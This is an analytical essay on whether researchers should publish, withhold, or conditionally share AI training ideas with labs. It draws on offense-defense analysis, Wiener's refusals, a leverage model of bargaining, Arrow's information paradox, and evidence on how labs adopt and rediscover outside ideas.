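Openness has a good record in computer security, where researchers routinely publish the flaws they find. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. AI researchers who criticized the delay used the security argument for openness, saying that malicious users could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show how easy it was.

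Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine whether the comparison holds. They first ask whether attackers and defenders would obtain the knowledge without publication (*counterfactual possession*), and then whether each side could understand and use it. For defenders, they also ask how many people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and what it would cost to put in place everywhere. The table applies these factors to a software flaw and to the student's discovery, with careless AI developers in place of attackers.

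| Factor | A flaw in a program | A cheaper way to train models |
|---|---|---|
| Would the people who might cause harm get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are fairly easy to find | Perhaps, if they have strong research teams |
| Could they use it? | Yes, especially with ready-made attack code | Yes, if they can afford to train large models |
| Who would work on a defence? | The software company and outside programmers | Safety researchers, who gain little from the idea |
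| Does an effective defence exist? | Usually a repair that removes the flaw | No repair, only general safety measures |
| How hard is it to spread the defence? | Easy, through automatic updates | Hard, since every developer would have to adopt it |

Publication makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to use an idea but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A strong lab can work from a description of the idea, while a weaker one may need the code. A researcher could therefore keep some developers from using the idea by withholding the code, but probably not the leading labs.

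Other fields show that the case for disclosing a flaw depends on how easily it can be repaired. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths called this irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Publishing the blueprint of a machine for enriching uranium is a more extreme case, because the blueprint doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

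Shevlane and Dafoe think that weaknesses exploited by AI are often hard to fix, more like flaws in locks than flaws in software. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can stop people trusting a familiar voice. Automatic detection only partly helps. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered out the articles their detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than it does in computer security.

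That conclusion covers only part of the argument for openness, because the paper concentrates on deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of science, such as economic growth. In an appendix, the paper suggests that its framework also applies to careless users. In those cases, the defect is in the technology itself, so researchers may be able to fix it before they publish. This is a reason to delay a flawed but useful method rather than suppress it.

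Shevlane and Dafoe also argue against judging each paper separately. Any researcher can say that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and if everyone publishes for that reason, everything comes out. They would have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and judge the line of research that a paper belongs to. For example, some people thought GPT-2 was harmless because its users couldn't easily control what it wrote, but later models soon began to overcome that limitation.

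### Peer review and public scrutiny

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared. If the first team had kept its work private, it might never have learned that its conclusion was only partly right. A closed group can check its own work, but it has fewer people to do so, and they tend to share the same assumptions. Publication alone wasn't enough either, because someone still had to do the third study. Lan and colleagues want the field to adopt a standard system for auditing experiments.

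Outsiders also have no way to hold a closed group to account. *Strategies for differential divulgation of key ideas in AI* describes a trusted central authority that collects researchers' most important ideas and gives them all to a chosen team, which could then become a front-runner in the race to build AI. The team members' shared goal of preventing catastrophe would help them keep the secrets. The proposal assumes researchers have already solved the problem of creating such an authority. Even then, the public would have to trust people who had selected one another for their shared beliefs to use the power well, and could not check whether they did.

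This objection is strongest against groups that use what they keep secret. A student who tells nobody about a training method gains no power over anyone. Withholding the method does affect other people without consulting them, but so does publishing it, and the student can still decide to publish later, while a researcher who has published can't undo it.

Scrutiny of the labs is a better reason for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe note that open research lets outsiders see some of what labs are working on, which outsiders need in order to hold the labs accountable. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly argues that if a company's private models are far ahead of its public ones, power becomes concentrated in the company and society has less chance to prepare. The post accepts that giving access to selected outside researchers and policymakers would provide some of the same benefits.

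The labs are becoming less open. By April 2026, leading companies were increasingly restricting access to their most capable models because of the risk of misuse in biology and cybersecurity, according to CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026). There may be good reasons for each restriction, but independent researchers cannot make the labs more open simply by being open themselves, because a lab can read everything they publish whether or not it publishes anything in return.

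## The case for sharing on conditions, and when a condition has force

A researcher can choose who receives an idea, rather than publish it for every lab regardless of how the lab behaves or withhold it from all of them. Norbert Wiener made this choice publicly in *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), after an aircraft company asked him for help with guided missiles.

### Wiener's refusal and his later offer

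Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A scientist at the company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written during the Second World War for the National Defense Research Committee, a US government body. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply.

Scholars customarily gave scientific information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener thought Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that this practice was no longer necessarily innocent. He believed that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, without protecting anyone in the United States, and that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. He did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, so he had to take responsibility for who received his ideas.

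He disliked official secrecy just as much. During the war the military had restricted what scientists could tell each other, even within a single project. He expected the same policy in peacetime to make scientists irresponsible and eventually destroy science. He admitted that he was censoring his own ideas and that this might sound arbitrary, but wrote, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." He thought the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least.

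Wiener knew that the company could get the paper anyway, because it belonged to the government and was only out of print, so he called his protest "pro forma". He was still glad of the chance to raise the moral issue. He added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and he drew other scientists' attention to the letter so that they could make their own decisions. A 1942 report he wrote for the same committee, on predicting and smoothing time series, did become public as a book in 1949, according to a reference list in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015).

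Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called Wiener's refusal honourable but of limited use. Nobody can tell which findings will later have military uses, so Fenwick asked whether suppressing some of them didn't mean suppressing all new data. The objection is weak against Wiener's answer to the aircraft company, because he knew who was asking and why. It is much stronger against his promise about future publications, which required him to predict how his work would be used. Researchers who make sharing conditional on who the recipient is avoid some of the need to predict this.

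Wiener soon doubted that refusing was enough. In a 1947 passage in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), he argued that scientists could not suppress the new technology of automatic control, and that trying would at most leave it to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. He recommended explaining the work to the wider public and keeping to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology, though he had only "a very slight hope" that the good would outweigh the harm.

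Two years later he tried something closer to a bargain. A leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should develop automatic control mechanisms. In *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, Wiener (1949) told the head of the car workers' union that he had turned the company down unconditionally, because he expected such machines to lead to factories without employees and to disastrous unemployment. But others would soon suggest the same method to industry, so he offered his ideas to the union, provided that it took the danger seriously enough to form a policy. The union could help make the machines and use the profits for workers, or try to suppress the ideas completely, and Wiener would support either course without asking for any personal return. If the union wasn't interested, he would probably look for an industrial group with as liberal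 and honest a labour policy as possible, although he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

The offer gave the union little reason to act. Wiener told Reuther that the ideas were "very much in the air", so anyone who wanted them could wait. In the letter, he also described the machine, a cheap and fast computer connected to sensors and motors, before the union had agreed to anything. According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, his approaches to organised labour never led to the coordinated planning he wanted.

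### Conditions for people who build AI

MIRI's offer resembled Wiener's. MIRI was willing to share particular findings with groups committed to security and the common good, but would wait for such a group to approach it. A lab's managers could infer what sort of organisation MIRI admired, but not which change in their conduct would earn them access, so the offer put little pressure on them to change.

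Some supporters of interpretability research would share findings only with people who pledge not to use them to advance capabilities. This pledge is more specific and less demanding than a promise to stop building AI, and a lab's own safety researchers could make it. They would find it harder to keep than outsiders would, because their colleagues train the next model and their employer may expect to use whatever they learn.

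Another argument for conditions is reciprocity. A researcher who resents that labs use outsiders' work while publishing less of their own might share only with labs that give something back, such as their safety methods or access to their models.

There is good evidence that labs have become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now disclose none of the training code, model size, amount of data or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems. The newsletter Analytics Drift reported that 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 were released without training code, and that the average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index had dropped from 58 to 40 in one year. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that Anthropic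 and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside testers of their models publish, because the labs were worried about trade secrets.

Research papers from AI companies are also scarce. In July 2026 Celina Zhao described an analysis of these companies in *Science*, in an article that the blog Roughly Daily reproduced. The analysts, who included the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis, identified 317 AI companies that had been private and worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never supplied the first or last author of a paper or preprint. Together these companies accounted for one in a thousand AI papers published in 2025. OpenAI received nearly 40 percent of the citations in the data, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. These figures are little evidence of whether publishing has declined,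 and most of the 317 companies are not labs in the sense used here. The analysis also left out blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies now announce much of their work.

The article's explanation for the silence matters more for anyone hoping to trade ideas. A patent lets a drug company publish a discovery and still profit from it, but AI companies have learned that they often gain little by disclosing technical advances. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017 and patented aspects of it. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, said of the patents, "I don't think anybody's paying Google for that." If Google cannot make its competitors pay for a published idea, an independent researcher has little chance of doing so.

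Reciprocity therefore requires the researcher to keep the idea out of public view, which also keeps it from other academics, who don't deserve the penalty. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, instead wants academics to publish more research openly because the labs are publishing less, The Information (2026) reported in June. Either response is defensible as a matter of fairness, but a condition changes what a lab does only if the lab would lose more by going without the idea than by complying.

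### When a lab gains by complying

A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, makes this comparison exact. It treats the lab as a business that counts costs and benefits in money. Suppose the student with the cheaper training method offers it to a lab on the condition that the lab changes its conduct in some stated way.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | What the idea is worth to the lab | $50 million |
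| C | What the requested conduct would cost the lab | Varies with the request |
| r | Chance that the lab gets the idea without this researcher | Depends on who else has it |
| s | Chance that the researcher delivers the idea if the lab complies | 0.6 |
| t | Chance that the researcher shares it even if the lab refuses | 0.1 |

If the lab complies, it misses the idea only when every other source fails, which has probability 1 − r, and the researcher also fails to deliver, which has probability 1 − s. Its chance of getting the idea is therefore 1 − (1 − r)(1 − s), or r + (1 − r)s. If it refuses, the same reasoning gives r + (1 − r)t. Compliance raises the lab's chance by the difference, (s − t)(1 − r), and the lab gains by complying only if

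(s − t)(1 − r)V > C

The left side is the researcher's leverage.

Each quantity is the lab's estimate, and the researcher can influence some of them. The difference s − t measures how much the researcher's behaviour depends on the lab's. Someone who always publishes has s and t both equal to 1, and someone who never shares has both equal to 0, so neither has any leverage. A doctoral thesis needs results, so the lab may expect the student to publish the method within a few years whatever the lab does, which would make t high. A nonprofit with patient donors can withhold results for longer, so its managers can more easily persuade a lab that t is low. But they may have trouble persuading it that s is high if they are known for thinking that nobody should have such ideas.

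Refusing to share also has to remain worthwhile after the lab has rejected the condition. At that point the student can gain a publication by dropping the condition, and gains nothing from the lab by holding out. Stating the condition publicly helps, because abandoning it would then hurt the student's reputation. But the statement has to reveal that a cheaper method exists, which may prompt the lab's engineers to look for it.

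V is $50 million for a lab that would otherwise spend $250 million on the training runs concerned, because the method saves a fifth of the computation. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing rises fourfold each year. At that rate, an idea that saves $50 million this year would save $200 million next year. Waiting a year would then increase the student's leverage, as long as the chance that the lab still lacked the idea fell by less than three quarters.

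The lab will also lower its valuation to account for the chance that the trick fails. If its engineers think a trick from a small model has one chance in ten of working on a large one, they will value it at $5 million, and the student's leverage will also fall to a tenth of what it was.

### Why a lone refusal is weak

Suppose three other researchers have found the method independently and the lab could not find it alone. If each would share it with probability 0.5, the chance that none does is 0.5^3, or 0.125, so r is 0.875. With s − t at 0.5, the student's leverage is 0.5 × 0.125 × $50 million, or about $3.1 million.

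Now suppose the other three join the refusal, and each shares with probability only 0.1. The chance that none of them shares rises to 0.9^3, or 0.729, which makes r 0.271. The student's leverage is then about $18.2 million, nearly six times as much, although the idea and the student's resolve haven't changed.

A single member who is likely to share can greatly weaken a joint refusal. If two of the three keep their probability of sharing at 0.1 and the third stays at 0.5, the student's leverage falls to about $10.1 million. If the third is certain to share, it falls to zero. Leverage also falls as the group grows. With ten other holders who each share with probability 0.1, it is $8.7 million. A joint refusal therefore works best when few people have the idea and they know one another. Leo Szilard faced the same difficulty when he tried to organise physicists to hold back results on nuclear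 fission before the Second World War.

Researchers who hold the same idea gain still more if they act together both in rewarding compliance and in refusing. Suppose all four researchers behave as the student does, sharing with probability 0.6 if the lab complies and 0.1 if it refuses. The lab's chance of getting the idea from at least one of them is 1 − 0.4^4, or 97 percent, if it complies and 1 − 0.9^4, or 34 percent, if it refuses. The difference is worth $31.5 million. Wiener, by contrast, asked colleagues to decide independently. This respected their consciences, but it gave a company good reason to ask someone else after one of them refused.

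Even when the larger sums are at stake, there is a limit to what a researcher can demand. A lab with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day. It might accept a lot of outside testing in return for the student's method, but probably not a long delay to its products.

These results are sensitive to r, and the lab's own staff may also find the idea. If they have a 50% chance of doing so, independently of the outsiders, every figure above falls by half. How likely labs are to find outsiders' ideas themselves is an empirical question.

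### The harm done by a successful bargain

A condition has force because a lab that refused it would probably go without the idea, which also means that delivering the idea changes what the lab can build. When r is close to 1, the researcher has almost no leverage and does almost no harm by handing over the idea. As r approaches 0, the researcher can ask for a lot but becomes responsible for most of what the lab does with the idea.

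Let H be the harm to the public if the lab has the idea, and B the benefit to the public of the conduct requested. Compared with a refusal by the lab, a successful bargain raises the chance of the harm by (s − t)(1 − r), so it does good overall only if

B > (s − t)(1 − r)H

Suppose that H is $100 million. In the joint refusal, where the student had $18.2 million of leverage, delivering the idea does $36.5 million of expected harm, so the conduct the student asks for has to do more good than that. In the lone refusal, delivering the idea does only about $6.3 million of expected harm, but the student can ask only for conduct that costs the lab up to $3.1 million. If the student asks for the most that the lab would accept, each dollar the lab spends on complying has to do more than two dollars' worth of good in both cases. In general, B/C has to exceed H/V.

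A researcher should therefore ask for something that a lab can easily do and that helps other people a lot, which might include publishing a safety method the lab has already developed. A token concession would not be enough, even if the lab agreed to it at once, because sharing the idea does the same harm however little the researcher asks for.

The value of H depends on the researcher's aim. Someone who wants to slow the whole field may think that no change in a lab's conduct would make up for the harm, while someone who mainly fears careless developers may put H close to zero for a careful lab and have no need to bargain with it. Bargaining suits people between these positions, who think the idea would do some harm but a change in the lab's conduct could do more good.

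### Arrow's paradox

So far the lab has been able to value the idea, but a real lab would have to do so before seeing it. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1962) described a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information. Buyers don't know what the information is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying.

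Arrow expected buyers to fall back on cruder criteria, such as the average past value of similar information. That would be discouraging for the student, because labs hear from many people who believe they have found a better way to train models. If most of these ideas turn out to be worthless, a lab will offer almost nothing for any of them. Labs will take a researcher more seriously if their earlier ideas have worked.

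Patents and contracts solve only part of the problem. Arrow thought no legal protection could turn something as intangible as information fully into property, because using it productively reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change firms. Firms are also reluctant to promise confidentiality before they know what the promise would cover. Venture capitalists routinely refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements. In a survey of 243 corporations, nearly half would not examine an unsolicited idea until the sender had waived confidentiality.

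Arrow saw some good in the difficulty of selling information, because once information exists and costs nothing to pass on, society uses it best when everyone gets it free. People who favour withholding would reject this for dangerous information, but they too have to accept that a seller may lose control of an idea by showing it to a buyer.

The paradox is worse when the researcher wants the lab to act in a certain way instead of paying money. A lab can pay at the moment it receives the idea. If it instead promises to let outsiders test its models for the next five years, it receives the idea at the start and no longer needs the researcher while the promise runs. The researcher could insist that the lab first do something it can't undo, such as publishing a safety method. But then the lab has to give up something valuable for an idea it hasn't seen, from someone who might not deliver it.

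### Revealing part of the idea

*Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) reviews ways for sellers to get around the paradox without legal protection. One is to disclose part of the idea as evidence of its quality and charge for the rest. The student might reveal the size of the saving, or how it varies with model size, and withhold the pattern that the programmer has to put in by hand.

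In Anton and Yao's model two firms see the disclosed part, and each offers the seller a contract for the rest. The contract pays the seller if the firm's project makes a profit and makes the seller pay if it doesn't. Such terms suit a seller with a good idea better than a bluffer, so a seller who can afford a larger loss has to reveal less to be believed. Let α be the chance that a firm succeeds with its own knowledge, θ the chance that it succeeds with the seller's idea, and L the most that the seller can afford to lose. If none of the idea has legal protection, their formula for the seller's expected earnings reduces to

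(θ/α − 1)L

A seller whose idea raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, and who can risk $10,000, can therefore expect to earn $5,000. As long as the amount at risk is small compared with the prize, this sum is the same whether success is worth $1 million or $1 billion. A poor seller also has to reveal almost the whole idea before the firms will believe in it.

This puts a doctoral student at a disadvantage. A reputation can serve as a stake in place of money, but an established professor has more of it to lose by making a false claim. Anton and Yao also found that a seller who owns one legally protected part should sell it first, because the proceeds provide a larger stake for selling the rest. Selling the code first would not help the student, because copyright protects the code but not the idea behind it, and an engineer who reads the code learns the idea.

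Someone selling a training method has one advantage over the sellers in Anton and Yao's models, who cannot demonstrate an idea without giving it away. The student could ask the lab for a set of texts, train a small model on them, and return the model with a record of the computation used. The lab's engineers might still work out the method by examining the model, and a demonstration on a small model would leave them uncertain whether the method works on large ones.

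In another of Anton and Yao's models, the seller reveals everything to one firm and then threatens to tell its competitor. The firm pays to remain the only firm with the idea, and the threat is credible because the competitor would pay too. A researcher trying to prevent harm can hardly use this method. Carrying out the threat would give the idea to a second lab, possibly a more careless one, and a lab that understood the researcher's motives would not expect the researcher to do so.

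### Intermediaries and secure hardware

A trusted intermediary could evaluate the idea and tell the lab how valuable it is. Anton and Yao suggest that a venture capitalist can do this for an invention, because an investor has a weaker incentive to take it than a firm that would use it directly. For the student, the intermediary might be a nonprofit with enough computing power to test the method on a medium-sized model. It could report a saving of about a fifth but not disclose the method until the lab had met the condition.

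Whoever does this job has to understand the work well, and labs want to hire people who do. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* describes the salaries companies offer such experts as astronomical. An expert who joins a lab takes the secret along. A lab could also hire the student and get the method and any later ideas without bargaining over its own conduct. Groups that test models for labs have the right skills, but they depend on the labs for access. Labs have tried to control what these groups publish, which shows how a lab might use that dependence.

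An intermediary that could forget the idea would be safer. *Conditional Recall* (2025) uses the example of a spy selling a list of names to show that the paradox disappears if buyers forget whatever they decline to buy. People can't forget on demand, but a computer program can. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that buyer and seller each send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The seller's agent reveals the idea there, and the two agents negotiate. If they agree, the program releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller; otherwise it deletes everything.

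In the basic version of the proposal, the agents split the gain from trade equally, so a seller who could earn nothing from the idea alone receives half its value. The protection has limits, because somebody may break into the hardware. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. If each colluder has a chance d of detection, one detection exposes them all, and each then pays a penalty F, the secret is safe as long as its value is no more than

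k[1 − (1 − d)^k]F / (1 − d)^k

With three colluders and a 50% chance of detecting each one, this limit is 21 times the penalty, so a $50 million idea would need penalties of about $2.4 million.

The agents also have to know when it is safe to talk. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten language models as sellers of ten inventions, in 2,000 runs, and had another model score how much each reply revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was 0.30 when the seller's instructions described an ordinary, unprotected setting and 0.45 when they described a secure one. A passing security check raised it only to 0.47, while a failing one cut it to 0.09. After a passing check, seven models revealed more and three revealed less, with GPT-4o's score falling by about 71 percent. The models noticed danger well but did not reliably recognise safety. They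 also believed unproved claims of security too readily, which a dishonest buyer could exploit. None of the runs took place in real secure hardware, and newer models may do better.

The buyer's agent would have to judge whether the saving from the student's method would hold for large models, and a convincing test could need far more computing power than the secure hardware has. Conditions on a lab's conduct are also harder to enforce than payment. A program can exchange an idea for money in one step because it controls both, but it can't make a lab keep admitting outside testers for years. The lab could place a deposit under the program's control and lose it if it broke the promise, but someone outside the program would still have to find out whether it had.

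## Do labs need outside ideas, and would they soon find them anyway?

Labs use outside ideas. Four well-known ones came from a small Chinese software company, two university groups and an online contest. Each appeared in a large AI developer's model within about a year of publication.

*Rotary position embeddings* give a language model the order of the words. Attention treats a sentence as an unordered collection unless something marks each word's place, and early models added a fixed code for each position. Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi Technology in Shenzhen instead rotated the list of numbers representing each word by an angle proportional to the word's position. When the model compares words at positions m and n, the two rotations partly cancel, so position affects the result only through the distance m − n. Better position encodings helped make today's very long inputs possible,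 according to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*.

*FlashAttention* computes the same result as ordinary attention, but faster. The usual method wrote a score for every pair of words to the chip's large, slow memory and then read it back. Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, worked through the scores in blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory.

*Direct preference optimization*, also from Stanford, simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback by removing the separate model that predicts people's ratings. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can instead train the language model directly on pairs of answers, making it more likely to give the answer people preferred and less likely to give the one they rejected.

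*Muon* is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a network's settings to reduce its errors. These adjustments tend to be strong in a few directions and weak in the rest, and Muon evens them out. Keller Jordan and others developed it for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, later reviewed the contest's improvements and classed Muon as a breakthrough that originated there, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*.

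| Idea | Published | An early large adopter | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | April 2021 | Google, in PaLM, April 2022 | 12 months |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | Meta, in part, in LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 months |
| Direct preference optimization | May 2023 | Mistral, in Mixtral, December 2023 | 7 months |
| Muon | October 2024 | Moonshot AI, in Moonlight, February 2025 | 4 months |

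These successes were picked in hindsight, and labs ignored far more ideas than they adopted. The companies that adopted these ideas also described their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer publish how they train their largest models, so outsiders can't trace ideas into those models in the same way.

The delays show how soon a company used a public idea, but not how long it would have taken to find the idea on its own.

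### The Hungry Hungry Hippos case

The inventors of all four were trying to make models better or cheaper to train. Safety researchers worry more about findings like the student's, which come from trying to understand a model. The example they discuss most is H3, a 2022 language model design whose paper cited Anthropic's research on induction heads.

Attention compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as much computation. H3 replaces most of the attention with a *state space model*, which carries a running summary forward from word to word. The computation this needs grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. The designers wanted this mechanism to manage associative recall, in which a model sees a list of pairs and then completes a pair from its first half. Anthropic's research helped them explain how attention does this. Hyena, a later design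 that built on H3, credited the same research.

*Interpretability externalities case study* says the two papers would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, because this type of design seemed unlikely to end up in the best models. It still describes taking the risks of publishing more seriously afterwards, since the worry had until then been mostly theoretical. One commenter replied that earlier papers had also credited interpretability for an advance, but that none of those advances, as far as the commenter knew, had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. There is at least one exception. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new way of seeing what an image network responds to, which helped them find a better network than any before it.

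The same commenter pointed out that because so few advances last, a single case is weak evidence either way, and one that did last could have a very large effect. The forecast about H3's type of design now looks less safe. Kimi K3, a leading 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a hybrid form of linear attention, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary on its successor by She Zongming (2026). Linear attention is related to H3's mechanism and avoids the same steep growth in computation. But researchers had been looking for forms of attention that need less computation since well before the induction heads paper, and customers who want long inputs gave them enough reason to continue. So the author may have been right about the timelines even if wrong about the design.

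### How much progress comes from ideas

Better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) draws on an estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). At that rate, training becomes about 2.7 times as efficient each year. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) gives about 6 for modern models. Such a wide range means nobody can measure this rate well yet.

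Even so, the figures give a rough limit on how much one person can delay a lab by withholding a method. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies the yearly gains from better hardware, more spending and better methods (1.5 × 2.5 × 3) and rounds the result down to a conservative estimate of tenfold growth in effective computation each year. The student's method would give a lab 1.25 times as much effective computation, which a lab growing at that rate gains in ln(1.25)/ln(10) of a year, or about five weeks. If the saving held for large models and a lab never found the method, its models would reach each level of capability about five weeks later. A lab in a close race might pay a lot to avoid that delay, but it is a small one for someone who wants to slow AI down and would have to keep the method secret permanently.

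In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) asked how much of the difference between models comes from ideas. They collected scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to divide the differences in score among four causes: the computation used in training, the release date (which stands for progress that all developers share), the developer, and whatever was particular to the model.

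Among the best models, computation accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The computation used for the top model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress made training only 7.5 times as efficient. Ideas mattered much more for small models. The minimum computation a major developer needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, and secret and shared techniques contributed about equally to such savings.

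This suggests that a leading lab needs chips more than it needs outsiders' ideas. But a regression on differences can't detect an idea that every developer already used in 2022, such as the transformer, even if they all depend on it. The sample also ends in March 2025, when developers had only begun to train models to reason at length before answering. And although 7.5 is small compared with 5,000, a lab that spends billions of dollars on computing would pay a great deal for methods that make that computing go 7.5 times as far.

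### Small improvements and the ones that need scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with modern components, swapped single components for older ones, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same quality. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than half. Their gains also overlapped, so a modern model was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design before the transformer, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

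This weakens the student's bargaining position. A 1.25x saving is typical of the small improvements, and a lab that already uses several others may gain less than that from one more. If the lab finds a different trick that removes the same waste, the student's idea would also add little.

Small improvements like these could not explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues think much of the rest came from changes that help more in larger training runs. In their experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a low standard of quality, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They extrapolated to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer. Correcting how developers divided computation between model size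 and the amount of training text added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from transformers with at most 29 million settings to training runs many thousands of times larger. It depends heavily on the exact slope of the LSTM's improvement, although the two changes kept a majority share when Gundlach and colleagues varied that slope. They also left a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which might come from better data or many small ideas. Such a count would not include FlashAttention, because it saves time without reducing the number of calculations.

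Both of the large changes came from inside big companies, the transformer from Google and the correction from DeepMind, which Google owned. Outsiders lack the computing power to see how much such changes help large models. An idea of this kind may help a small model only a little, or even make it worse, so a doctoral student could have one without recognizing its value. Outsiders can still contribute ideas that labs build on. The transformer depends on attention, which Yoshua Bengio and two academic colleagues had introduced three years earlier for machine translation.

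The NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough measure of how much work small improvements take. Contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain, in 82 documented steps that averaged about 4 percent each. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each step. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, a saving like the student's would take about 360 hours, or about $54,000 at METR's assumed $150 an hour.

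METR stresses that its estimate is very uncertain. Improvements also become harder to find as a contest goes on, and a trick that speeds up a two-minute training run may not help one that lasts months. But if a lab can produce plausible small tricks for tens of thousands of dollars each, it has little reason to change its conduct to get an untested one.

### How long rediscovery takes

Scientists often make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. We can't estimate the probability of rediscovery from lists like theirs, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. They also leave out people who were close to a discovery and stopped when someone else published it. If the first finder doesn't publish, those people keep working, so a withheld idea is more likely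 to be discovered a second time than a published one.

Google researchers had found part of the idea behind FlashAttention before Dao and colleagues at Stanford published it. In December 2021, five months earlier, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats showed that attention needs far less memory if a program computes it piece by piece. Their method wasn't much faster than standard attention, but Google would have had the memory savings even if the Stanford group had withheld its work.

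Other ideas stayed undiscovered for years although many capable people had reason to look for them. Developers used the transformer for almost four years before anyone published rotary embeddings, which take a few lines of code. Adam had been the usual optimizer for nearly a decade before Muon displaced it in the speedrun. Some lab may have found a similar improvement earlier and kept it secret, but if none did, these cases show that well-funded researchers can miss a small idea for years.

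The best-known recent case of catching up began in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, without explaining how it had trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, 130 days later and published its method. DeepSeek knew that OpenAI had succeeded and roughly what the result looked like, whereas a lab that has never heard of the student's idea would have no such clue. But the leading labs have more researchers and computing power than DeepSeek had.

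In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this kind of gap more generally. For each major model whose weights (the trained settings) anyone can download, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The gap at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

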